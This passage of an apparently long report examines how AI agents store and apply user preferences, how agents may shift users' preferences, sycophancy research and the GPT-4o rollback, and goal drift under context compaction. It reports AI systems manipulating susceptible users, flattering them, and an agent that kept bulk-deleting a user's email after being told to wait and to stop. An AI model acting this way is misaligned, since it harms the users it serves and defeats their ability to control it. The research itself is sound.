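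The expiry here is tied to an event rather than a date, because Ana could not have known in May when the company card would work again. Jiang and colleagues similarly distinguish lasting preferences from interests that may end with the situation they are tied to, such as a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation.

An expired entry can still be useful. Ana needs a record of the May payment to claim her money back. *PACMI* (2026) argues that a memory may remain valid as history after it is no longer a good guide to action. The paper also proposes tracking which memories depend on which others. If the agent had inferred from the card that Ana collects air miles, it should reconsider that inference too.

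*HabitusMem* (2026) gives a reason to mark a preference as withdrawn instead of deleting it. In one test case, several answer options, each worded differently, rely on a preference the user has withdrawn. The marked record lets the agent recognise and avoid all of them, whereas an agent that had deleted the preference could not have identified them.

### Three ways to get a stored preference wrong

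If the agent books a 6:10 flight in July, it may have forgotten "nothing before seven". If it books the cheap late return after Ana has decided to be home for dinner, it is applying an outdated preference. If it opens a letter to the tax office with "Hi", it is wrongly applying the greeting Ana prefers for Luc. A single satisfaction score would not distinguish these errors. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore scores separately whether an answer follows the user's latest preference and whether an outdated one influences it. A bland answer that ignores both preferences passes only the second test.

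#### Forgetting, and failing to use what the agent remembers

An agent that fails to act on a preference has not always forgotten it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of 50 simulated users in *Know It, Act on It*. For each preference, they asked the system a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and separately gave it a task in which the preference mattered, such as planning a spring picnic.

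Recall depended heavily on how the user had revealed the preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 99.3% of preferences that users had stated outright, but only 49.0% of those they had revealed in passing, for example in an email they wanted polished. Even the best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall, and they did worst on preferences about health and therapy. Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from conversations and searches them, raised the share of preferences that GPT-4o-mini acted on from 16.3% to 54.6%.

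Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap in real corrections that one programmer had given to coding agents. They tested six models on 19 later tasks with 29 checks:

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No record of past corrections | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with software checking the work against them | 70.1% |

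Checking the work made a difference, but selecting the relevant rules made almost none. In a larger test with simulated users, the full TellOnce system learned from corrections and then worked on new tasks without further corrections. On general office-style scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference in every round without memory, in 81.5% of rounds with the best competing memory system, and in 39.2% with TellOnce. On travel planning, which is closer to Ana's case, it did so in 56.2% of rounds without memory, 15.6% with the best competing system, and 12.6% with TellOnce, so the competing system did nearly as well.

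Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, studied preferences about how an agent should help, such as whether it should confirm before acting or send unrequested reminders. Four simulated users, based on television characters whose identities were disguised, each had 14 such preferences for work and 14 for personal life. They worked with the agent for 99 sessions over four simulated months, reacting to what it did but never naming the setting they wanted. Five events each changed one preference. The table gives averages over four models, in per cent. Random choice would score 45.2 in the first column.

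| Memory | Right setting | Right both at work and in personal life, where they differ | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| Text file that the agent reads in full | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 |
| Search over past messages | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| MemOS, another searchable memory | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| None, but the researchers tell the agent the right setting | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

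The searchable memories did no better than no memory at all, mainly because they retrieved the wrong things. Searching by similarity finds earlier events that resemble the present task, so it is a poor way to find a rule about how to behave. In a sample of cases, the searchable memories supplied an applicable preference in 7 of 334, while the text file did so in 60 of 111. In one case, every system had stored a user's objection to an unrequested reminder, but a search of the past messages returned the reminder without the objection, and the agent chose to send more reminders.

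The last row shows that models can choose the right setting if someone states it at the moment of decision, but they don't always act on that choice. One model chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section giving three reasons for its answer.

#### Applying a stale preference

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested how models handle remarks that make an older memory obsolete without mentioning it. For example, a user who cycles to work says months later that she has broken her leg, then asks for help planning her commute. For each of 400 such scenarios, the researchers asked whether the old fact still held, made a request that wrongly assumed it did, and set a task that depended on the change. The best model they tested got 55.2% right overall, and models often accepted the false assumption.

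*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests models on users' preferences instead of facts. It contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Life events change some of the users' preferences, but the users don't announce the changes. For example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. Models choose among five replies, one of which often fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of the 4,245 questions right, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

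Stale preferences explain only part of these low scores. The old preference accounted for 29.2% of wrong answers, compared with 25% if errors had been spread evenly. Accuracy was only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. The researchers had also removed easy questions by keeping only those that five models answered wrongly without the history.

A smaller experiment isolated the problem better by giving two newer models only the relevant conversations for 200 questions about changed preferences. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. In a check of 60 cases, a majority of the human annotators chose the intended new preference in 87% of them, so people could usually infer the change.

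But the annotators chose among five values for a preference that had in fact changed. In the same paper's 13-week study of 160 people, large shifts in several related preferences followed only 17.5% of planned life events. An agent that revised Ana's preferences after every event in her life would usually be wrong, and she could tell it in one sentence whether they had changed.

Memory can also make an agent perform worse if it keeps outdated preferences. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one simulated user who gives up spicy food and pork. A memory that maintained a summary crossed out the old preferences, while a searchable memory kept returning them because they resembled the new request. *TEPA* (2026) reports that, after users' preferences had fully reversed, an agent whose memory only added entries succeeded 13.8% of the time. An agent with no memory succeeded 83.7% of the time, since it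 could follow the user's recent feedback without an old profile interfering. An agent whose memory tested new preferences and revoked old ones did about as well as the agent with no memory.

#### Applying a preference where it does not belong

Although the text file in Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment was the best form of memory overall, it was the worst at keeping work and personal life separate. One user asked the agent, in a personal session, to take one task at a time. The file listed this as a general rule and a later correction from a work session only as a narrow exception. In work sessions, three of the four models kept to one task at a time in every run, although this user wanted them to organise several topics together.

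Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a set of memories about a user and a request about a different part of the user's life. In the median model, irrelevant memories distorted the answer in 53% of cases. The researchers had searched for combinations likely to cause this, so it will happen less often in ordinary use. *OP-Bench* (2026) traces such errors partly to models giving retrieved memories much more attention than the user's question, even after adjustment for length.

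A relevant memory can also have too much influence. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) extracted preferences from real conversations, then asked open questions on the same topic but in a different situation, sampling ten answers to each. With a memory system, all ten gave essentially the same answer for about 34% of questions, compared with 9.5% when the model read the full history. If Ana once praised a quiet hotel near a station, her agent might suggest only hotels like it, and she would not hear about other kinds she might enjoy.

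*Always-On Agents* (2026) criticises preference benchmarks for treating stronger adherence as better, even though an agent should sometimes not apply a stored preference. The tests of stale and misplaced preferences begin to correct this.

### Should an agent forget?

Privacy is one reason for an agent to forget what it has stored about a user, and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns against bringing up what the user considers private or has forgotten. Old preferences are another reason, as the results in *TEPA* suggest. Some entries were also wrong from the start because the system misread an ambiguous signal, and they can influence the agent long afterward.

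The disadvantage of forgetting is that Ana has to repeat herself. It is a small annoyance if the agent forgets her time zone, but a serious problem if it forgets an allergy. She must also keep checking whether the agent still has the information she gave it. Long and Chilton suggest telling users what the system has and hasn't saved, so that they know when to repeat an instruction.

Some systems let memories fade automatically. MemoryBank, which the same survey describes, reinforces memories that are important or often used and lets neglected ones decay. Relying on frequency alone would work badly for Ana, because the agent would strengthen the personal-card habit each time it proposed the card, while an allergy she mentioned once would fade unless the system had marked it as important.

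An expiry condition works better for the card, because the agent stops acting on the exception but keeps a record of it. Expiry doesn't protect privacy, because the record remains, so Ana needs to be able to delete an entry as well as withdraw it. Deletion also has to cover the summaries and inferences the system derived from the entry. If the developer has already trained a model on the entry, deleting the text will not undo what the model learned.

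## When the principal's preferences change, and when the agent changes them

An agent's record of what Ana wants can be accurate in March and out of date by September because her preferences have changed. How the agent should respond depends on why they changed, and sometimes the agent is part of the reason.

### Why Ana might want something different

Ana changed her mind in June, when she put dinner at home ahead of saving €80. The flights and prices are the same as before, but she now ranks the flights differently, so the agent should replace the old instruction.

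Suppose instead that her client in Lyon moves their meetings from eleven to three. Ana now wants a later flight, but only because her circumstances have changed. She would want the early one again if the meetings moved back. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of someone who doesn't want breakfast because she has just eaten it. They doubt that this should count as a change in her values, but point out that current methods of learning preferences don't distinguish a change in values from a change in circumstances.

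Some preferences form only during the work. In March, Ana has no opinion on whether to stay near the station or in the old town, so the agent has no preference to learn. After four trips, she has a firm one. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research suggesting that making a choice can itself change what people value, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

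The agent can also cause the change. For example, months of direct flights can make Ana unwilling to change planes. Carroll and colleagues define an agent as influencing a person if her preferences develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing. This covers good influence as well as bad, since a tutor or a therapist is supposed to change people. It also covers some preferences that form during the work. If the agent booked only hotels near the station, it helped form Ana's opinion of them.

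Any of these causes could lead Ana to say "Book me something direct," so her feedback does not show which one did. She will be satisfied with the result even if the agent has changed her preferences. If people like Ana judged their agents' work in the autumn, an agent that had shifted its principal's preferences toward what it was already doing would score as well as one that had learned what she wanted. To distinguish the two, researchers would need a record of what she wanted in March and a group of similar people who had worked without an agent.

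### A model in which preferences can change

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a system that acts step by step. Like an assistance game, it has states, actions and a rule for the next state. Its reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it change in what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, written M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the world, such as the flights on sale and the bookings already made.
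- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she judges a step, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood.
- A is the set of actions the agent can take.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given their present states and the agent's action. The agent's action can therefore change θ as well as s.
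- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the reward for a step as the person judges it in cognitive state θ. There is one such function for every θ in Θ.

In the standard model, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. In a DR-MDP, the same trip might score 8 by Ana's March preferences and 3 by her September ones, so calculating a total requires first choosing which preferences to use for each step. The choice does not matter if one policy is best by all the preferences she could come to have. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

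Carroll and colleagues argue that we still have to decide whose judgement counts if we treat θ as one more fact about the world and use a single reward function that depends on it. The natural way to do this is to score each step by the preferences the person has at that step, which already makes that decision and can have bad results.

### Why an agent might change someone to please him

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His reward for each action depends on the state he is in:

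| Bob's state | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Bob starts in his natural state, and the system maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each moment. If it influences him at every step, it receives −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100H − 200 over H steps. If it never influences him, it receives a total of 10H.

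| Number of steps | Always influence Bob | Never influence Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over more than two steps, the best policy is to influence Bob every time. But in his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with two cognitive states, where the agent can move the person from the first to the second but not back. If the agent can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than without it, every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. Suppose Ana would rate her trips 6 out of 10 on average with her present tastes, and 8 if she got used to airport hotels. Even if her annoyance at being persuaded lost the agent 20 points, it would recover them in ten trips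 and gain from every trip after that.

Designers can shorten the horizon over which the agent optimizes, so that it has less time to influence people or benefit from influencing them. But a short horizon also leaves out the long-run harms of influence. Clickbait raises a user's engagement now and lowers her trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only for the next click will recommend it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

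Bob's case uses invented numbers and assumes that the system can predict exactly how he will change. A language model that books flights does no such calculation, but the argument is about what training rewards. If a developer retrains an agent on how satisfied its users are over months, any behaviour that makes them easier to satisfy will raise its score, whether or not anyone intended it to.

### Serving only the preferences the person started with

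Scoring every step by the person's initial preferences, R_θ₀, does not always remove the incentive. If Bob is in his natural state when the system learns his preferences, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist then, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later lost interest by chance, the system would draw him back in, because that scores 100 under his original preferences and his new ones don't count.

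Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically relearning Bob's preferences may not help, because as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist, he will keep asking for more. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, approves of while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if he was about to question them. An agent that followed only the preferences Ana had in March would keep booking the cheap late return, however often she asked to be home for dinner.

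Serving the initial preferences can even change the person. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to become one. He then finds he dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him to continue, which loses 10 points per step when scored by his new preferences.

### Eight notions of alignment

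Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts.

| Notion | How it scores the agent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's preferences at that step | The agent gains by making her easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Every step by her preferences at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influencing Bob pays even over one step |
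| Initial reward | Every step by her preferences at the start | It locks in old preferences, and can make her miserable later, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences she would have had by then without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on those preferences, and may still influence her, as with Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but her preferences must develop just as they would have without the agent | Often the agent can do little or nothing |
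| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by her present preferences | The agent plans worse, and may still influence her, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose, and the agent may still move her away from those preferences |
| ParetoUD | The agent may act only if every set of preferences she could come to have rates the result at least as high as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

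They compare final reward to standard RLHF because annotators judge an answer after reading it. If a model can win annotators over by flattering them or hiding something, training rewards it for doing so.

The two most cautious rules tend to end in inaction. Under constrained real-time reward, the agent must not alter how the person's preferences would otherwise develop. Showing Bob a conspiracy theory does alter this, so his agent can only do nothing. Ana's agent would have a similar problem, since almost any trip it books might teach her something about what she likes.

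ParetoUD permits influence only if all the person's possible selves accept it. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", the condition in the table. Among the policies that meet this condition, the agent must choose one that can't be swapped for another to benefit one self without making another worse off. By natural Bob's preferences, every act of influence scores −100 where inaction would have scored 10, a loss of 110. By influenced Bob's preferences, the same act is a gain of 200, but ParetoUD does not let one self's gain make up for another's loss, so in Bob's case a single act of influence rules a policy out. The rule would still let Ana's agent find the same seat on the same flight for €30 less, because none of her possible selves would object. If the agent had to trade sleep against money, some possible Ana would probably object.

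Carroll and colleagues use a second example to show that no formula based only on the rewards can settle every case of this kind. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Her rewards are numerically identical to Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. If those people are right, such a formula will get one of the two cases wrong, because it must treat them alike.

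A designer could reply that the model lacks information, and that a person's true reward function would show why Bob's case differs from Diana's. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists. Even if it does, they doubt that anyone could learn it, because people's feedback also reflects their biases, moods and mistaken beliefs. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each rule can fail, but don't show how often it would fail for someone delegating ordinary work.

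### Which self has authority?

Philosophers have long discussed a similar question about people whose own choices change what they value. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers a man who, when he was young, wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would still want this later. He no longer has that desire, and most people would say that it gives him no reason to write poems now. Parfit thinks this is awkward for anyone who holds that a rational person cares equally about every part of his life, because they have to explain why his future desires count but his past ones don't.

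In another of Parfit's cases, a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks her to when he is older and has lost his ideals. If she refuses when he asks in middle age, she keeps her promise to the young man but goes against the wishes of her husband as he is now. Carroll and colleagues describe a modern equivalent in which Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order her some.

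Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Big Decisions* (2006), argues that some choices change people so deeply that they judge by different standards afterward. Neither the old standards nor the new ones are obviously the right ones for judging the choice. She also describes drifting, in which someone makes such a change in small steps without noticing that she is making a big decision. An agent that makes dozens of small decisions a month for someone could help that person drift.

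L. A. Paul adds in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often cannot know what their later life will be like. Someone deciding whether to have a first child can't work out how much she would value it, because the experience would teach her something she cannot learn any other way and may also change what she cares about. Paul suggests she can still choose by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become.

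Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats the problem as a group decision. The chooser takes a weighted average of how much her past, present and future selves value each outcome. For Bob, this means giving influenced Bob a weight of w and natural Bob a weight of 1 − w. Each act of influence is then worth −100(1 − w) + 100w, and doing nothing is worth 10(1 − w) − 100w. On this approach, the system should influence Bob if w is above about 35%. If influenced Bob's feelings were twice as strong, so that his scores were 200 and −200, the threshold would fall to about 22%. Bob's ratings don't determine the weights or how to compare the strength of the two selves' feelings, and the answer depends on both.

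These philosophers mostly consider a person who chooses for herself. With an AI agent, someone else's system helps decide which self she becomes, and that self gives the later feedback. The company behind the system may also earn more from one self than from another. Carroll and colleagues conclude from this literature that there may be no definitive standard. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends through changes of heart without a theory of how to do it.

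### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because in real cases it would probably often recommend doing nothing. They assume that systems will influence the people who regularly use them, and propose to limit that influence. Their evidence for the influence comes mostly from social media. In one randomised study, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported feeling better.

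They describe preferences as layered, changing over time, and partly constructed through interaction. The layers are short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. When Ana considers a 6:10 flight, for example, she may want to sleep, aim to keep the trip cheap, and think of herself as someone who is home for dinner. Their model also separates what the agent does from how the system presents information and asks questions. Designers control the presentation and the questions, and these can change people too.

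The agent tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being within five limits, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences:

- **Inner coherence:** it may not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, she should not strongly prefer another course that was readily available.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences may not move too far from where they would otherwise have been.
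- **Epistemic integrity:** the factual errors on which her preferences rest should not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the agent is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence limits how far an agent may shift a person's preferences, but it leaves open which baseline and limits to use. Let Δ(t) be the distance at step t between the average preferences a person would have with the agent and those she would have under some baseline. The agent must keep every Δ(t) below a maximum, δ_max, and the sum of all of them below a budget, B. This sum counts a lasting change again at every step. If the agent introduces Ana to night trains and her preferences stay 0.1 away from the baseline, the change has used 10 units of the budget after 100 trips, even though her preferences haven't shifted any further. A small B would therefore rule out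 harmless changes that last, while a large B would leave room for brief but drastic ones.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the person judges by the preferences she ends up with. Bob would endorse having become a conspiracy theorist. Epistemic integrity might protect him, since his new preferences rest on false beliefs. It would not protect Ana if the agent gave her more expensive tastes without misinforming her. Her protection would then depend on bounded influence, and so on the values someone chose for δ_max, B and the baseline.

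Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they don't specify how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, distance or error, how strict the limits should be, or which baseline to use. They suggest that a human tutor might be the baseline for a teaching system, and they recognize that inaction is the wrong baseline for someone whose present course involves addiction or violence. Designers still have to make these choices, each of which partly decides which self has authority. Kanwal and Tran also think that a system with little lasting influence may not need such an elaborate approach, which might be true of an agent that only books Ana's flights.

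### What happens when developers train on approval

Most of the evidence from language models concerns sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. A sycophantic agent makes its principal's feedback less useful, even if it does not change what she wants. If she approves when the agent agrees with her, it learns to agree, and its agreement gives her less reason to correct herself when she is mistaken.

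In an early experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the approval of simulated users. The models went beyond agreement and learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when only 2% of users were susceptible, while behaving well with the rest. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens in products.

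A real case followed a few months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had begun to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. In the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reported.

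Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to rely on the users' reactions. The company described its explanation as an early assessment. The update changed several things at once, so the episode does not show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

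#### Do people's preferences teach models to agree?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that people's preferences are a weaker cause of sycophancy than many researchers had assumed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They examined three datasets in which people judged competing answers. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

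| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People tended to prefer agreeable answers, but often when the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer had a 23.4-percentage-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. What a model learns from human approval therefore depends on who gives that approval and what the researchers ask them to judge.

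*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models, using three benchmarks. The models learned most of their sycophancy before preference training. By the end of instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, their sycophancy scores were at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

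These results weaken the claim that sycophancy comes from approval. They do not rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause in GPT-4o, because neither study trained a model on ratings from live users. Later training also made a difference in some cases. OLMo 3, one of the open models, sided with the user's stated opinion in 79.6% of answers after instruction tuning and 93.5% in the final version. Most of the increase came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

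The percentages also depend on the test. *SycEval*, one of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that this benchmark varies the timing and strength of the objection together. The paper also cites a finding that models changed 46% of their answers when the user only asked "are you sure?". That question doesn't state an opinion, so at least some of those changes may reflect uncertainty rather than a wish to please.

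#### Personalisation

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect from giving a model information about its user. They gave 14 models messages designed to invite undue agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised the rate, even when that person was not the user. A long analytical text on other topics lowered it slightly.

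This is a drawback of the stored preferences that help an agent serve Ana. If she believes that the cheapest fares to Lyon are always on Tuesdays, an agent that has read her profile may be more likely to go along with it. The effect is modest. Each model answered only one message, so the study does not show whether agreement grows over months of work.

### Does drift remain with an ideal user?

Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, argues that a system's answers gradually come to depend less on the user's current message and more on their shared history, while the user finds the system ever more helpful. Yao calls this process "alignment drift". Each answer contains guesses about the user, which stay in the context and become the basis for further guesses.

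In Yao's main example, a tired user says several times that she doesn't want to finish a report that night. The assistant knows that she fears losing her job, so it takes each refusal to mean that she needs an easier way to write the report. She eventually gives in, feels proud of the result and trusts the assistant more. Throughout, the assistant gives more weight to its picture of her than to her explicit refusals.

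Yao argues that some drift remains even with an idealised user, so the user's tiredness and the muddle of personal detail she had shared cannot fully explain it. Yao calls this minimum "structural drift". The claim depends on a simulation by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*.

A simulated user starts out giving a statement a 50% probability of being true. The statement is true. In each of 100 rounds, she says "true" or "false" with the probability she currently gives each. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth with probability 60%, and gives her one report. With probability π, it is sycophantic and picks whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise, it truthfully reports one of the two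 pieces, chosen at random. The user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, but she assumes that the chatbot is always impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds on one side by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. One misleading report raises her belief in the falsehood from 50% to 60%, which makes her more likely to voice it in the next round and so to receive another misleading report. She becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it. With a chatbot that is always impartial, the chance that she ever becomes this sure is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Even at π = 0.1, this outcome was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, and at π = 1 it happened in half of the conversations.

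The simulation supports less than Yao claims. The user's belief drifts, but the chatbot answers in the same way throughout. It keeps no history, and when it is sycophantic, it responds to the opinion the user has just expressed. Yao defines drift as a weakening link between the answer and the current message, yet in the simulation the harm comes from following that message too closely. The result also depends on sycophancy, since an impartial chatbot almost never misleads the same user. The simulation therefore does not show that long interaction inevitably produces a minimum amount of drift.

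The user is also less than ideal because she is wrong about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues corrected this in a further version, in which she knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and works out how far to trust it. She was misled less often but was still vulnerable.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything also helped but did not solve the problem. Suppose it is always sycophantic but can report only real evidence. When she voices the falsehood, at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6² = 0.64). An impartial chatbot would have given her a misleading report only 40% of the time. An agent can also mislead Ana with true statements. If she says the hotel by the station is probably the best, it can mention the good reviews and leave out the building site next door.

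Experiments still need to test whether assistants drift as Yao describes. The personalisation results offer some support, since models did agree too readily when given a history that revealed someone's personality. The results also suggest that a long context alone does not cause this, because the analytical text had the opposite effect. A direct test would have an assistant work with the same people for months and then compare how it responds to a plain refusal with and without their shared history in its context.

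## How agents depart from their instructions during long tasks

In June, Ana's agent accepts a dinner in Lyon without asking her, although she never withdrew her instruction to ask first. Goal drift of this kind can happen in several ways:

- The software summarises the history, and the summary omits the instruction.
- The instruction is still in the text, but recent material outweighs it, such as forty emails from organisers who want a quick answer.
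- A subgoal replaces the goal. Ana asks the agent to clear a backlog of mail so that she can concentrate on her clients, and it goes on treating an empty inbox as the aim.
- The agent continues a pattern in its own history. It has accepted twenty invitations that Ana approved one by one, and it accepts the next one because acceptance is what usually follows.
- The instruction conflicts with values the model acquired in training. Ana tells the agent to ignore a persistent recruiter, and it sends him a polite reply.

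*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. Either the goal is missing from the text the model reads, or it is there but the model fails to connect it to the thing it concerns. The system can restore a missing instruction, but repeating an instruction may do little for an agent that already has it in the text it reads and follows something else.

### An inbox in February 2026

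Summer Yue, who directs research on alignment and safety for Meta's superintelligence team (Fortune, 2026), had been trying out OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots. She asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete in her inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). In her real inbox, the agent started deleting mail in bulk. Within about three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

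According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the summarising of a long history, and her instruction was lost in the process. This is plausible, but she had not ruled out other causes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that when someone suggested the agent might also have had instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find and might have missed something. A lost instruction would also not explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop, unless those messages failed to reach the model while it was working. Accounts also differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman wrote that it deleted the entire inbox, while TechBriefly (2026) reported more than 200 emails.

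In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could produce such a case. They gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox, tools for reading and deleting mail, and Yue's constraint. When the history passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the software summarised it, and the agent received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted mail without approval afterwards.

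Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the constraint. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary omitted it (37%). In one session, the summary changed the job to deleting promotional and spam mail. When the user repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted mail in 13 sessions, down from 30.

### Which instructions a summary loses

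Wang and colleagues call an instruction like Yue's a side constraint. It governs how the agent does the task, and the task would still make sense without it. They placed 15 such constraints at the start of long chats, tool-using sessions and research jobs, then compressed the text using various methods. On average, the methods retained 17% of the constraints. GPT-5.4-mini retained the most, but its rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the material. The chat histories were especially hard because each joined about 128 separate conversations on average.

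Summaries of real work lose less. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 coding sessions from the *SWE-chat* collection. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Ana's rule about invitations concerns how to work, a kind of instruction that summaries often lose.

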